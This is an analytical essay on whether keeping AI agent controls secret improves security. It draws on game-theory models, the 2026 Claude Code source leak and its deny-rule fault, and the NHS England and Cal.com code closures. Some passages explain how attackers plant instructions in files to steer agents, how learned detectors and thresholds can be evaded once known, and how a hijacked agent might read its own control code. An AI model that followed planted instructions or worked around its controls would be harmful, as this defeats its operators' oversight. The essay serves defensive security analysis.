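Suppose that hiding the source makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If only attackers lose access, their success rate falls to K/(λt), and secrecy protects the system. If defenders have also had to test without the source, their t hours of testing were equivalent to only t/λ hours with it, so the two effects cancel and the attackers' success rate is still K/t. For example, let λ be 4, within the range of 3 to 5 that Anderson quotes for mature systems. After 10,000 hours of testing without the source, defenders have removed only as many flaws as they would have in 2,500 hours with it. But attackers without the source need four times as long to find one of the remaining flaws, so they still succeed about once every 10,000 hours.

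A company's own staff can still see its closed code, but Anderson argued that outsiders soon do most of the testing. Dozens of employees may work on a large commercial product for months, and then tens of thousands of people try the trial version. Their combined effort outweighs the employees' head start, even if λ is as high as 100.

That answer is much less convincing for a small control library. Suppose employees have tested the code for *a* hours with the source and outsiders have tested it for *b* hours. Anderson's formula gives attackers a success rate of K/(*a* + *b*) if the code is open and K/(λ*a* + *b*) if it is closed. With 1,000 employee hours, 100,000 outside hours and a λ of 4, attackers need only about 3% longer to break the closed version. With 1,000 employee hours and only 200 outside hours, they need 3.5 times as long to break the closed version as the open one. To offset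 that difference, publication would have to raise outside testing from 200 hours to 3,200. Anthropic's own staff found the server-name flaw after the code had been public for five months, so the sandbox runtime may be closer to the second case.

Anderson's result assumes that a program has enough flaws for statistics to apply, that the flaws are independent, that people find them at random, and that developers fix them immediately. He didn't think real systems were symmetrical, and he wanted the theorem to direct attention to where these assumptions fail.

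A small control can fail the first condition. Anderson was thinking of products with dozens or hundreds of known flaws, and the sandbox runtime has two. With so few, chance doesn't average out, so one person's decision to read one file can determine who finds a flaw first.

Flaws can also be related to each other. Banks protect cash machine PINs with special processors, which had been around for some 20 years when Anderson wrote. The design was fairly obscure, although some manuals were online. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. No attacks had been published in the previous two decades because few people were trying to find them. The online manuals hadn't helped because hardly anyone outside the payment industry, and nobody with the right skills, read them.

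Delays in fixing flaws break the symmetry between attackers and defenders, because openness mainly helps attackers until users install a patch. Anderson cites a study of IBM's mainframe software in which the company fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them. He also notes that most network attacks of his day used flaws that already had a patch.

Attackers have a further advantage, because they need only one flaw and defenders have to find them all. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker finds one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours removes roughly 1,000 flaws, so the chance that these include the attacker's is about 0.1%. His most important point for controls is that assurance depends on the scrutiny a component actually gets, not on "what it might get in theory".

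Other effects favour openness. Programmers may write more carefully when they expect strangers to read their code, which lowers K. Vendors of closed products tend to keep quiet about flaws until bad publicity forces them to act. Anderson had little data on the size of these effects. He observed that Windows and Linux each had about 50 reported flaws a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users to test it. He took this as a sign that Linux made up for having fewer users through better code or better testing. This inference is loose, since reported flaws aren't the same as actual ones. He suggested that a better test would follow a program that had split into open and closed versions.

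### Attacks that can be repeated

Anderson's formula treats every hour of testing alike, no matter who does it or where. Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security policy in the Clinton White House, asked when an attacker gets to try again. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) set out to explain how the computer expert's slogan, "there is no security through obscurity", and the military's, "loose lips sink ships", could both be right.

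In an early draft, Swire compares a military base with software. Nobody expects the military to reveal where a base's booby traps are, he writes, but a software developer often has to reveal much about the code before other people will trust it and know how to run it. In his model, hiding a defence matters most against the first attack. A hidden trap may catch one intruder, but if that intruder escapes and tells others where it is, the trap will catch nobody else unless the defender moves it.

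Secrecy therefore protects a system less when attacks are frequent, when attackers learn a lot from each attempt, and when they share what they learn. It protects more when defenders can change the system between attacks. Swire weighs this protection against how much disclosure helps defenders, and Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* outlines the four cases that result. In what he calls the open source case, disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little. In the military case, it helps attackers a lot and defenders little. It helps both sides considerably in the information-sharing case, and neither side much in the public-domain case.

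Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, calls the model semi-mathematical because Swire ranks each factor only as high or low. It can sort clear cases but can't show exactly when disclosure becomes better than secrecy. In a comment on the same blog, Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn. His one clear example was surveillance, which depends entirely on keeping sources and methods secret. He also conceded that attackers who can keep trying need only adequate information, not the best, which weakens the case for secrecy.

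Dave Aitel, who worked at a security company, raised the most useful objection. In *Re: Security & Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) argued that a program isn't like a booby trap because an attacker can run a single copy as many times as necessary. Swire replied that attackers can't do this when the software runs on someone else's system and they have no continuous access to it.

The premise that attackers couldn't learn as much without the published code is much stronger for a gateway on Amazon's servers than for Claude Code's sandbox. Anyone can install the sandbox on a laptop and attack it repeatedly without the maker noticing, so hiding its source would delay attackers only for a limited time. Each attempt on a company's gateway goes through a machine that the attacker doesn't control and may leave a log entry, and the operator can change the policy before the next attempt.

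### Who goes looking

Swire and Anderson mostly take the attackers and defenders as given, but secrecy may also affect who chooses to search for flaws. Park and Park (2026) model this choice with game theory in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* and describe their work as the first rigorous model of the question.

The players in Park and Park's model are people who search systems for flaws. An honest searcher reports a flaw so that the developer can fix it, while a malicious one exploits or sells it. Each player chooses to examine one system or none. Examining an open system costs nothing, and examining a closed one costs k. Park and Park's definition of openness covers readable code and documentation, as well as promises not to sue researchers and payments for the flaws they report.

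Whoever finds a flaw first wins the system. If n people examine the same system, player i wins with probability

p_i = w(s_i) / (w(s_1) + w(s_2) + … + w(s_n))

where s_i is the player's skill and w is a function that gives more skilled players more weight. Two equally skilled players each have a one-half chance, and someone who searches alone is certain to win.

The simplest version has two players, one open system and one closed system. Winning either system is worth V_B to a malicious player and a smaller amount, V_G, to an honest one. This assumption is plausible because a serious flaw can sell for a life-changing sum, whereas honest researchers usually work for modest payments or reputation, or out of a sense of duty. A player chooses the closed system if the increase in their chance of winning, multiplied by the reward, exceeds k, the cost of entry. Malicious players have more to gain,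 so this cost deters honest players first.

Park and Park prove that if V_B ≥ 2k, a broken closed system is more likely to have a malicious winner than a broken open one. The factor of two comes from considering the case where every player chooses the open system. The least skilled player would win less than half the time, so if that player were malicious, they would expect less than V_B/2. If they alone switched to the closed system, they would win for certain and keep V_B − k. When V_B ≥ 2k, this is at least V_B/2, so switching is better and some malicious players will do it. If k is more than V_B/2, the closed system may not be worth attacking for anyone.

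### A case with two searchers

Suppose the two players are equally skilled and each is malicious with probability 0.2. A win is worth 10 to a malicious player and 3 to an honest one, and examining the closed system reduces a player's payoff by 2.

If malicious players choose the closed system and honest ones choose the open system, a malicious player meets a rival in the closed system only 20% of the time, so its chance of winning is 0.9 and its expected profit is 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. If it switched to the open system, it would face an honest rival 80% of the time, and its chance of winning would fall to 0.6 and its expected profit to 6. An honest player expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from the open system and only 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 from the closed one. Neither type gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium.

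Secrecy deters all the players who would have reported a flaw but none who would have exploited one, so a malicious player breaks the closed system whenever at least one of the two players is malicious. The probability that a malicious player breaks the system is therefore 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 if it is closed, compared with 0 if it is open.

If the cost rises to 6, a malicious player who moves to the closed system alone makes 10 − 6 = 4, but expects 5 from sharing the open one. Both players therefore choose the open system whatever their type, and a malicious player wins it with probability 0.2. Nobody chooses the closed system, so it is the safer of the two. At costs between these two values, malicious players split between the systems.

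| Cost of examining the closed system | How often a malicious player chooses it | Chance that a malicious player breaks the closed system first | Chance that a malicious player breaks the open system first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Always | 0.36 | 0 |
| 4 | Half the time | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 4.5 | A quarter of the time | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 6 | Never | 0 | 0.20 |

In the row for a cost of 4.5, the condition V_B ≥ 2k still holds, since 10 is more than 9, and anyone who breaks the closed system is certain to be malicious. But a malicious player is less likely to break the closed system than the open one, because most of the time nobody examines the closed system. The two-player result applies only to systems that somebody breaks, while a developer cares about the overall chance of an attack.

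Park and Park's Theorem 1 deals with this by adding players. The number of players is now uncertain, but its average is known, and the two systems can differ in value. Honest and malicious players have the same range of skills. Rewards vary between players but tend to be higher for malicious ones, and examining the open system is still free.

Under these assumptions, if someone breaks a system, the winner is more likely to be honest when the system is open than when it is closed. If the average number of searchers is large enough, an honest player is also more likely overall to win the open system than the closed one. If, in addition, very high rewards are rarer among honest players than malicious ones by at least a fixed factor, a malicious player is more likely overall to win the closed system than the open one. The number of searchers matters because, when it is large, somebody almost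 certainly examines each system. If five people examine a system on average, the chance that nobody does is about 0.7%. A further theorem extends these comparisons to many open and closed systems.

The crowd size needed varies widely. Park and Park calculate cautious upper limits for a population in which 20% of searchers are malicious. An average of six searchers is enough when entry is easy, skills are similar and malicious rewards are on average twice the honest ones. The limit is 16 in one intermediate case, and it rises to 4,303 when entry is hard, skills vary widely and the rewards are nearly equal. These figures are reassuring for a popular operating system, but a control library may not attract even 16 serious searchers.

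### Testing the model on a control that few people read

A developer deciding whether to publish is comparing two versions of the same system, while everyone else's systems stay as they are. In the example with a cost of 2, if the owner of the closed system publishes it, there are two identical open systems. If each player picks one at random, a malicious player breaks any given one first with probability 0.15. Publication therefore cuts the owner's risk from 0.36 to 0.15 but raises the neighbour's from 0 to 0.15, because the neighbour's open system had been safe partly because the closed one was a more tempting target. If the cost had been 6, publication would have raised the owner's risk from 0 to 0.15.

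Park and Park leave out what happens after discovery, so they count a win by an honest player as a success for security, even though real repairs take time. In the example with a cost of 2, an honest player breaks the open system first with probability 0.96. The open system would lose its advantage if attackers exploited more than 37.5% of these discoveries before the fix reached users. That leaves a comfortable margin, but at a cost of 4 the threshold falls to about 9%. Attackers could plausibly exceed that after a public repair with no advisory, like the one for the server-name flaw.

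The example also leaves out the developer's own staff, and adding them changes it more than anything else. Suppose each system's maker employs one tester who is as skilled as the outsiders and reads the code for free. A malicious player who enters the closed system alone now wins only half the time, for a profit of 5 − 2 = 3. In the open system, with one outside rival and one employee, the same player wins a third of the time and expects 3.33. All the outsiders therefore stay with the open system. A malicious player breaks it first with probability 0.13, while the closed system's risk is 0, which reverses the earlier result. Among many players, one employee would hardly matter, which was also Anderson's argument about trial users.

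The assumption that open systems take no effort to examine is equally questionable. Park and Park's result requires it only for some honest players, such as people who find a flaw by accident. They acknowledge that the result doesn't carry over automatically if everyone has to make even a little effort. As the number of searchers grows and each one's chance of winning falls, only people who expect very large rewards still find any system worth examining. The mix of honest and malicious searchers can then become the same for open and closed systems. Park and Park think openness would usually still be better with realistic numbers of searchers and little effort required.

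Reading a security library properly takes considerable effort, though. Suppose, in the original example, that examining the open system costs 3 and the closed one 5. An honest player can't profit from examining either, so examines neither. A malicious player still can, and prefers the open system because it costs less. The probabilities from the first case then swap, so a malicious player breaks the open system first with probability 0.36 and the closed one with probability 0. When reading published code carefully takes more effort than it is worth to honest people, publishing it only makes attacks easier.

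These toy figures don't measure any real control, but they show which assumptions the argument for openness depends on. Those assumptions are weakest for a library that few people read, unless cheap AI review brings in more honest readers. The models also assume that a repair can remove a flaw, which is a poor description of a learned detector's errors.

The models give a developer no reason to rely on the secrecy of a sandbox that anyone can install, and Kerckhoffs gave a good reason not to. But the models also give little support to the idea that publishing the code is enough. In these models, publication helps when it attracts honest people to search for flaws, which depends on how much effort it takes to read the code and on the reward for finding something. By Park and Park's broad definition, a library with public code is only partly open if its maker's reward programme excludes whole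 classes of flaw.

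## One leak and two closures in 2026

In Park and Park's model, the effort needed to search a system affects who will search it. AI models greatly reduced that effort during 2026. Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos Preview model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it gave access only to selected organisations, for defensive work under Project Glasswing. The Cloud Security Alliance says these organisations reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, in software they maintained or depended on.

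In the spring of 2026, Anthropic accidentally made Claude Code's source public, while a software company and a health service decided to hide code they had already published.

### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with an internal debugging file included by mistake. Users normally receive the program in a compressed form that is hard to read. The debugging file, called a source map, links the compressed code to the original code, and this one contained all of the original. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* reports about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. The packaging settings did not exclude the file, so anyone who installed that release received it.

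Anthropic blamed human error and said the release had exposed no customer data or credentials (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way about 13 months earlier, in February 2025.

The leak let outsiders read the code that enforced Claude Code's permission rules, which they had previously known mainly from the documentation and from trying them out. In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak*, Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium said the code gave insight into how the tool "enforces permissions and resists abuse". The leak didn't include the weights of the Claude models, any access tokens or the rules that particular operators had written.

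Trend Micro reports that within hours of the leak, people had posted the code in thousands of GitHub repositories. Anthropic withdrew the release and sent copyright takedown notices, but the code is still available online.

Within a day, criminals were also offering fake copies that installed password-stealing malware. Trend Micro found 104 repositories with related names created within a week of the leak and confirmed that two of them distributed malware. The group behind them had probably been running similar schemes since February, using the names of more than 25 software products. The scheme relied on the leak's publicity and didn't require any real Claude Code. An official release would have been harder to exploit this way, because people would have known where to find the genuine code.

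Within days of the leak, the security company Adversa AI reported a critical fault in how Claude Code enforces deny rules. Anthropic has since fixed it.

One reading is that secrecy had protected the control, since Adversa reported the existing fault only once the code was readable, and an attacker with the same file could have found it just as quickly. The opposite reading is that secrecy had kept the fault from being fixed. Operators use deny rules for the actions they most want to prevent, and they had been relying on a faulty mechanism that competent outsiders couldn't easily inspect. Once outsiders could read the code, they reported the fault and Anthropic repaired it.

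Adversa's researchers almost certainly read the leaked code. Their report, as SecurityWeek quotes it, includes a programmer's comment explaining the design, and compressed code normally leaves such comments out. They may not have needed the leak, since outsiders had already found many other flaws in Claude Code without official access to its source. But the comment gave the designers' reason for thinking the mechanism was safe, which is a good place to start looking for a mistake. The leak probably shortened the search, but it is impossible to say by how much.

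SecurityWeek doesn't mention any attack that used the fault. An attacker would also have had to get past the model, which refused some of the obviously malicious commands in Adversa's tests. Adversa rightly didn't treat these refusals as a substitute for working rules. The lack of known attacks favours the first reading only slightly, because theft through an agent can look like authorised activity in the logs.

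The second reading also depends on the assumption that outsiders would have found the fault sooner if Anthropic had published the code from the start. There is reason to doubt this, because outsiders missed one of the sandbox runtime's flaws for five months while its code was public. Claude Code's source attracted much more attention because it was a famous company's secret. An ordinary release of the same files might have attracted a few readers, or none with the right skills.

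Neither reading is clearly right, but the leak is evidence against relying on secrecy in the long term. Anthropic didn't choose when outsiders began reading its permission code, and attackers got the code on the same day as researchers. A planned release would at least have let the company review the code first.

### Cal.com and the blueprint argument

Two weeks later, on 14 April, the scheduling software company Cal.com announced that it would stop publishing its code after five years. A co-founder, Pumfleet (2026), gave security as the only reason in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*. Pumfleet argued that publishing code has become "like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault" because an AI model can systematically scan a whole public codebase. Previously, finding an exploitable flaw took a skilled person a lot of time, and people rarely had the patience to check everything.

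Kerckhoffs held that a system should stay secure even when attackers know how it works. But large programs contain flaws that their owners don't know about, and published source code may reveal them to anyone who reads it carefully enough. Pumfleet argues that this now takes little effort.

Pumfleet's main example is a 27-year-old flaw that AI found in the BSD kernel, along with working attacks produced within hours. It's FOSS's *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"* says the flaw was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security, and that Claude Mythos found it and it has since been patched. The flaw survived 27 years in public code, which weakens the case for relying on volunteers to read code. But the AI search led to a repair, and the searchers could read the code because it was public, which weakens the case for closing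 it.

Critics of the closure replied that defenders can use the same tools. It's FOSS points to Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel and appears to use AI-assisted testing to find and patch bugs. The site also argues that fewer people read closed code, and that outside researchers found two famous flaws, Heartbleed and Log4Shell, because they could audit the code.

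Pumfleet partly anticipates the first reply by observing that each commercial AI scanner reports different flaws, so a company can't get one reliable list to work through. This does make defence harder, but it is also a reason to have more people read the code. If the scanners overlap so little, a company that runs one or two of them will miss flaws that an outsider with another scanner might report.

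The case is a weaker test of either position because, according to Pumfleet's announcement, the code running Cal.com's service had "significantly diverged" from the version it was leaving public, with major rewrites of authentication and data handling. It's FOSS takes this to mean that the public repository and the live service were already quite different. If so, neither volunteers nor attackers reading the public code had been seeing the live version of some of the parts that mattered most for customers' data, and closing the repository took less away from attackers than the announcement implied.

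Pumfleet cites no attack on Cal.com itself. The company still offers a free version, Cal.diy, under the MIT licence, but it lacks the features for teams and organisations, and the documentation directs commercial users to the paid product. The site It's FOSS wonders whether AI was the real reason or a convenient excuse. FOSS Force, which quotes Pumfleet's statement that "Open source is dead", also doubts that closing the code will work as well as the company expects. If the motive was commercial, the company's decision is weaker evidence that the danger was large, though the blueprint argument could still be right.

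### NHS England's order

NHS England, which runs England's health service, issued a similar order on 29 April. From 11 May, all its source code repositories had to be "private by default", and staff needed approval from an engineering board to keep one public. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* quotes NHS England's reasoning that public repositories made staff more likely to disclose configuration details or design decisions by accident, and that models such as Mythos could draw useful conclusions from them. A spokesperson said the restriction was temporary while the organisation assessed the new models.

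The order followed a warning from researchers who had used Mythos to find flaws in open-source software that NHS services use. One of them, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz of the non-profit Software Stewardship Lab, said that attackers could seriously affect public services through the flaws, but that restricting access to the code wouldn't improve security. This objection to the order carries some weight because Harbuz had found the problem and had no reason to play it down. Hiding a repository leaves the flaw in the running service, and if the flaw is in a shared component that others publish, attackers can still read that component.

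Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at the earlier NHS technology unit NHSX, argued in *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026) that most of the repositories contain data sets, guidance, research tools or page designs, and that nothing in these could realistically cause a security incident. Eden added that others had already copied the code, and that AI tools can also examine finished programs and live websites. Eden also recalled that the NHS had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app as soon as the app was available. Millions of people installed the app and hostile states had reason to study it, but according to Eden the published code caused no security incidents.

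Some security specialists supported the order. Saif Abed, who runs a cybersecurity consultancy, told Digital Health News that it was a sensible temporary step, but that he expected a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan to follow. The best defence of closure is that it can give an organisation time to find and repair flaws before attackers search the same code, provided the organisation uses that time well. There is some doubt about how much the order had to do with Mythos, since NHS England had already removed its open-source policy pages in December 2025, in what it called a routine clean-up.

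The Government Digital Service, which sets digital standards across the UK government, published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* on 14 May. It advised departments to keep code open by default. It accepted that source code can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty" and speed up an attacker's analysis, and that AI may increase this effect. But it considered this advantage small compared with the risk from having flaws and fixing them too slowly. It also warned that keeping code private can make repairs seem less urgent, and that private code tends to change over time until it is difficult to publish again.

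The guidance does allow exceptions, but a team that wants to close code has to write a short threat model stating who the attacker is, what extra help publication would give them and how harm could realistically follow. Exceptions should be narrow and temporary, and leaders should review them periodically. Before publishing anything, a team also needs a named owner for the code, a way for outsiders to report flaws, and deadlines for repairing serious ones. The service expects a team that can't meet these conditions to fix or retire the system, and doesn't accept making the code private instead.

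The guidance doesn't mention NHS England, but Willison (2026), in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*, cites Eden's view that the guidance was an unusually public disagreement for the civil service. It had little practical effect on the NHS. Kimmich and John (2026), in *Open by Default After AI*, explain that NHS England has considerable independence and that the government enforces its digital standards inconsistently. Elsewhere the old policy continued. Stevens (2026), in *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data's code to open source*, describes how in September the housing ministry published the code of a system for managing data about its Homes for Ukraine scheme, while allowing exceptions for security.

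NHS England had called the restriction temporary, but its order still stood on 23 November, more than six months later. In *Public code does not stay public by itself*, Näder (2026) reports that at least 152 repositories across four NHS-related organisations had disappeared from their public locations since the start of September. About a third of the organisations' repositories had gone since May. Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for public code. Some of the repositories may have moved or closed for unrelated reasons, but the overall trend is clearly towards closure.

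Many of the withdrawn files remain available. List (2026) reports in *The Code The British Government Doesn't Want You To See (Any More)* that a volunteer known as Jonty keeps a list of repositories that UK government bodies have removed, along with copies. List found that these were mostly web code, data analysis and odds and ends. Closure can still hide changes made after the copies, and the copies become less useful as the live code changes, but an old copy still shows any flaw in it that nobody has since repaired.

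### What cheap search changes

The UK government has since measured what it costs defenders to search public code for weaknesses. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a month-long trial in which teams from nine public bodies used AI models to scan their public repositories. They spent £13,000 on model use, or about £32 for each of the 407 findings, not counting staff time. Some of the weaknesses would have let an attacker bypass a login or run code remotely. The teams fixed all the critical ones and saw no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

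Chapman (2026) reports in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* that by December the programme had covered 548 repositories in 18 departments and produced 1,352 findings. The government again reported no sign of exploitation and committed another £24 million. It hasn't published how many of the findings were serious. Raw counts can mislead. OpenUK gives the example of a vendor's report of 18,016 vulnerability instances that came from only 886 distinct flaws.

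In the first trial, the defenders could search public code more easily because staff had checked it before publication and could send it to an AI company with little further review. Private code may contain passwords or personal data, so someone has to check for those first. Publishing code therefore makes it easier for the owner to have it searched, even if no volunteer reads it.

Outsiders have the same tools. Chris Nesbitt-Smith of the security company ControlPlane used two of Anthropic's Claude models to search 349 public codebases from 33 public bodies and found problems in two-thirds of them. *Researchers 'god-tier' flaws and leaked credentials in UK government's open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026) describes one case in which the Planning Inspectorate had left a working Microsoft credential in public for 18 months. The credential gave access to all of its SharePoint sites, which hold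 shared documents.

An outsider found the credential and reported it, which supporters of open code can cite in its favour. But anyone could have taken the credential for 18 months, and NHS England feared just this kind of accidental disclosure. Making the repository private wouldn't have solved the problem once the credential was out, because the owner would still have had to cancel it. Automatically checking the code for secrets before publication would have been a better safeguard than reading it later or hiding it.

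Anderson's formula from the previous section can compare the value of searching for flaws with the value of hiding the source. The small library has had 1,000 hours of testing by employees and 200 by outsiders, and a flaw is four times harder to find without the source. Suppose AI lets attackers do 100 hours of searching in one hour, and the owner can use the same tools to turn its 1,000 hours into 100,000. The table gives the average time attackers need to find a flaw, with K set to 1.

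| Who uses AI to search | Open code | Closed code |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,200 hours | 4,200 hours |
| Attackers only | 12 hours | 42 hours |
| Attackers and the owner | 1,002 hours | 4,002 hours |

If only attackers use AI, hiding the code gains the owner 30 hours and searching it gains 990. An owner who closes a repository and does nothing else is therefore much worse off than one who leaves it open and searches it thoroughly. But under the formula, doing both is still best, unless publication attracts a great deal of outside searching. The formula also assumes that the owner fixes each flaw immediately, which is increasingly the hard part. The government teams concluded that "Finding isn't the same as fixing" after AI agents produced possible flaws much faster than people could check them.

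The figure of four could change. AI models can analyse closed programs too, and Anthropic has reported that Mythos found flaws in some by working backwards from the files that users receive. Secrecy will protect very little if the models become almost as good at this as at reading source code, and more if they improve faster at reading source code. If AI made searching open code 100 times faster but searching closed programs only 10 times faster, and only the attackers used it, the closed library would last 420 hours instead of 42, or 35 times as long as the open one.

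Neither side offers a measurement. Eden says the tools are just as effective against closed code. A reader, nim-nim (2026), replies in *Closed source also has similar problems* that the work isn't as simple as pointing an AI agent at a program that converts the files back into readable instructions. The reader adds that researchers who publish flaws in closed products face more legal risk. If that risk deters honest researchers but not criminals, it produces the selection effect that Park and Park describe.

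Attackers may also get these abilities soon after defenders do. Kimmich and John cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four or five months earlier. They conclude that a closure justified by one restricted model won't stay justified for long. That doesn't quite follow, because when anyone can download a capable model, more people can search public code for flaws, so hiding the code could become more valuable. The short gap is a better argument for repairing flaws quickly. An organisation that closes its code to gain time has a few months to find and fix them, and by November NHS England had used more than six months.

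### The race after a fix or a rumour

AI shortens the search for a flaw most when an attacker already knows roughly where to look. In October 2026 a leak forced the developers of PHP, an open-source programming language used by many websites, to rush out a fix for a serious flaw, according to BriefTea's *32 UK government websites taken offline over serious flaw in PHP code*. Amazon saw attempted attacks soon afterwards.

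The operators of the 32 UK government sites took them offline because of the flaw, so the public lost access to them. On 22 October the chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said there were "no indications" of an intrusion.

Open code makes this race harder for defenders in one respect, because a model can help an attacker work out from a published repair what the old code allowed. Closed products have a similar problem, since an attacker can compare the program files from before and after an update. That takes more work, although AI reduces it. Both kinds of developer now have a stronger reason to prepare the release, the update and the advisory together. Publishing a repair without an advisory, as Anthropic did for the sandbox runtime, would be riskier against attackers who have these tools.

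### Proof instead of search

A formal proof is a mathematical argument, checked by a computer, that a program has a precisely stated property for every input the proof covers. It can show that no violations of that property remain for those inputs, which searching for flaws cannot do. Few projects attempt to write such proofs by hand because it takes experts so long.

AI models could make proofs affordable for more projects, as they have already done for searching for flaws. For example, a model might prove that no input up to a set size could make a control crash with a memory error, but the proof wouldn't apply to larger inputs.

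Making proofs easy to produce would change the balance between attackers and defenders more than faster search does. In Anderson's analysis, the attacker needs one flaw, while the defender has to find them all. A proof removes a whole class of flaws at once, so within that class the attacker's search speed no longer matters. Publishing the code then adds little risk, and it lets outsiders run the checker and confirm the result themselves, whereas users of a closed product have to take the company's word for it. A proof would make private code just as safe, so the benefit of publishing is greater trust.

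### From a scheduling app to a control layer

Permission rules are a good candidate for proof. A developer could try to prove that no command matching a deny rule ever runs. Such a proof would have ruled out the kind of fault that Adversa reported. It wouldn't cover an action that reaches the outside world by a route the rules don't check, and it could leave a gap if the developer misstated the property to be proved. A learned detector can't be proved correct in the same way, because nobody can define "harmful" precisely enough to prove that a model always recognises it.

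The finding that owners should search their own code first also applies to action controls. A control's developer can run the same scans for a similar price before anyone outside sees the code. An enforcement engine may also be much smaller than the hundreds of repositories in the government's trial, so its developer could afford to scan it repeatedly with different models. Anthropic can do this without volunteers, as can a company that keeps its gateway private.

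Eden's point that most NHS code is harmless doesn't apply to an enforcement engine, where every file affects which actions go through. A repository of page designs, by contrast, gives an attacker almost nothing. Even the Government Digital Service assumes, in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, that departments keep internal server names and security thresholds out of public repositories where publishing them would materially help an attacker. The UK's Service Standard, which Eden quotes in favour of openness, gives code that protects against fraud as an example of what a team may need to keep closed. A fraud check is more like a learned detector than a scheduling page is, because people can adjust their behaviour to pass it once they know how it works.

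A flaw in Cal.com's service could expose the data Cal.com holds, while a flaw in a coding agent's control could expose whatever the agent can reach, which may include source code and passwords for several other systems. But the agent flaw usually takes more steps to exploit. An attacker can often use a flaw in a public website directly, but to use a flaw in a sandbox they must first get an agent to run the right commands, perhaps by planting instructions in a file. The model may refuse, or another control may stop the action. A threat model for publishing a control should account for these extra steps and for the possibility that one planted file reaches many agents.

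How well a control can be kept secret also depends on where it runs. Cal.com's production code stays on the company's servers, so closing the repository deprives outsiders of the current version. The same would be true of a gateway that runs as a cloud service. Claude Code's permission rules run on the user's computer, where secrecy was already weak before the leak, and better analysis of closed programs will weaken it further.

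Unlike a scheduling app, an agent's control code also has to restrain software that might be reading it. An agent can read files on the machine where its harness is installed, and the model behind it may have seen public control code during training. Withholding the source from the public wouldn't necessarily keep it from an agent that hostile instructions had taken over, unless the operator also blocked the agent from reading the control's own files.

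## Which parts of a control lose strength when published

An attacker who reads about a control may gain nothing or may be able to defeat it on the first attempt, depending on which part they read. Kerckhoffs separated a cipher's design from its key, but a control layer also contains lists, thresholds and trained models, which are not quite either.

Legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019) studied a similar problem in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*. They asked when people can "game" an automated decision, such as a credit score, once they know how it works. A decision-maker often can't observe what it cares about, so it uses a measurable proxy. People can game the decision if the proxy is only loosely connected to what the decision-maker cares about and they can change the proxy for less than a favourable decision is worth to them. The change must also lead to a wrong decision,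 which it often doesn't. For example, someone who starts paying on time after learning that late payments lower a credit score becomes a better borrower, so a higher score is justified.

A rule that blocks network connections acts on the connection itself rather than on a proxy for it, so an agent that knows the rule still can't connect. A permission rule that checks the text of a command does use a proxy, since the same program can run under different text. A learned detector depends on proxies most of all, because it classifies text that an attacker can reword with almost no effort. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from its detector, which makes sense because an explanation is what game theorists call cheap talk, a statement that takes no effort to fake.

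Cofone and Strandburg conclude that gaming is feasible much less often than governments and companies claim when they refuse to disclose their methods. One reason they give is that a person may have to change many habits at once to change the output of a model that combines many features. This obstacle is weaker for a detector that judges an agent's actions, because the attacker can have a program make the changes.

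### Keys, rules and exceptions

A key works only while attackers don't know it. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so someone who knows everything else about the system still can't guess it. An owner who discovers a leak can cancel the key and issue another without changing the rest of the system.

A rule that denies all network access doesn't depend on secrecy, provided the rule is correct. An attacker can read the rule, its tests and the code that enforces it, and the agent's program still can't open a connection. Anyone could find the sandbox runtime's empty-list flaw in the published code, but once Anthropic had repaired it, knowing how the rule worked no longer helped an attacker.

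Few operators can block all network access, because most agents need some. The engineer's company, for example, has to allow access to the internal drive, and probably to a few code libraries and suppliers. How much an attacker gains from reading the list of allowed destinations depends on what is on it. If the only entry is an internal drive that requires a login, the attacker learns where the drive is but still can't log in. A list that includes a server strangers can also use is weak even if it is never published, and secrecy only delays an attacker, who has to guess the entry. The delay may be short for a popular service and long for an obscure one.

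A list of servers is harder to replace than a key because staff rely on the servers, so a company can't switch to different ones whenever the list leaks. The list also describes the company's infrastructure, which may help someone attack a different system.

The remaining parts also differ in how well they work once attackers know them, and in what an operator can do afterwards.

| Part | Does it still work when attackers know it? | What the operator can do after exposure |
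|---|---|---|
| Keys | No | Cancel them and issue new ones |
| A correct rule without exceptions | Yes | Nothing is necessary |
| Enforcement engine | Yes, apart from any faults in it | Repair each fault |
| The operator's exceptions | Partly | Remove risky entries, if staff can do without them |
| Detector threshold | Partly, since attackers know what score to stay under | Change it, and accept more false alarms or more misses |
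| Detector weights | Much less well | Retrain the detector, though old copies remain public |
| Tests | Yes for rules, but a detector's tests show what its maker has covered | Write new tests |
| Logs | The control still works, but logs can reveal the exceptions and private data | Very little |

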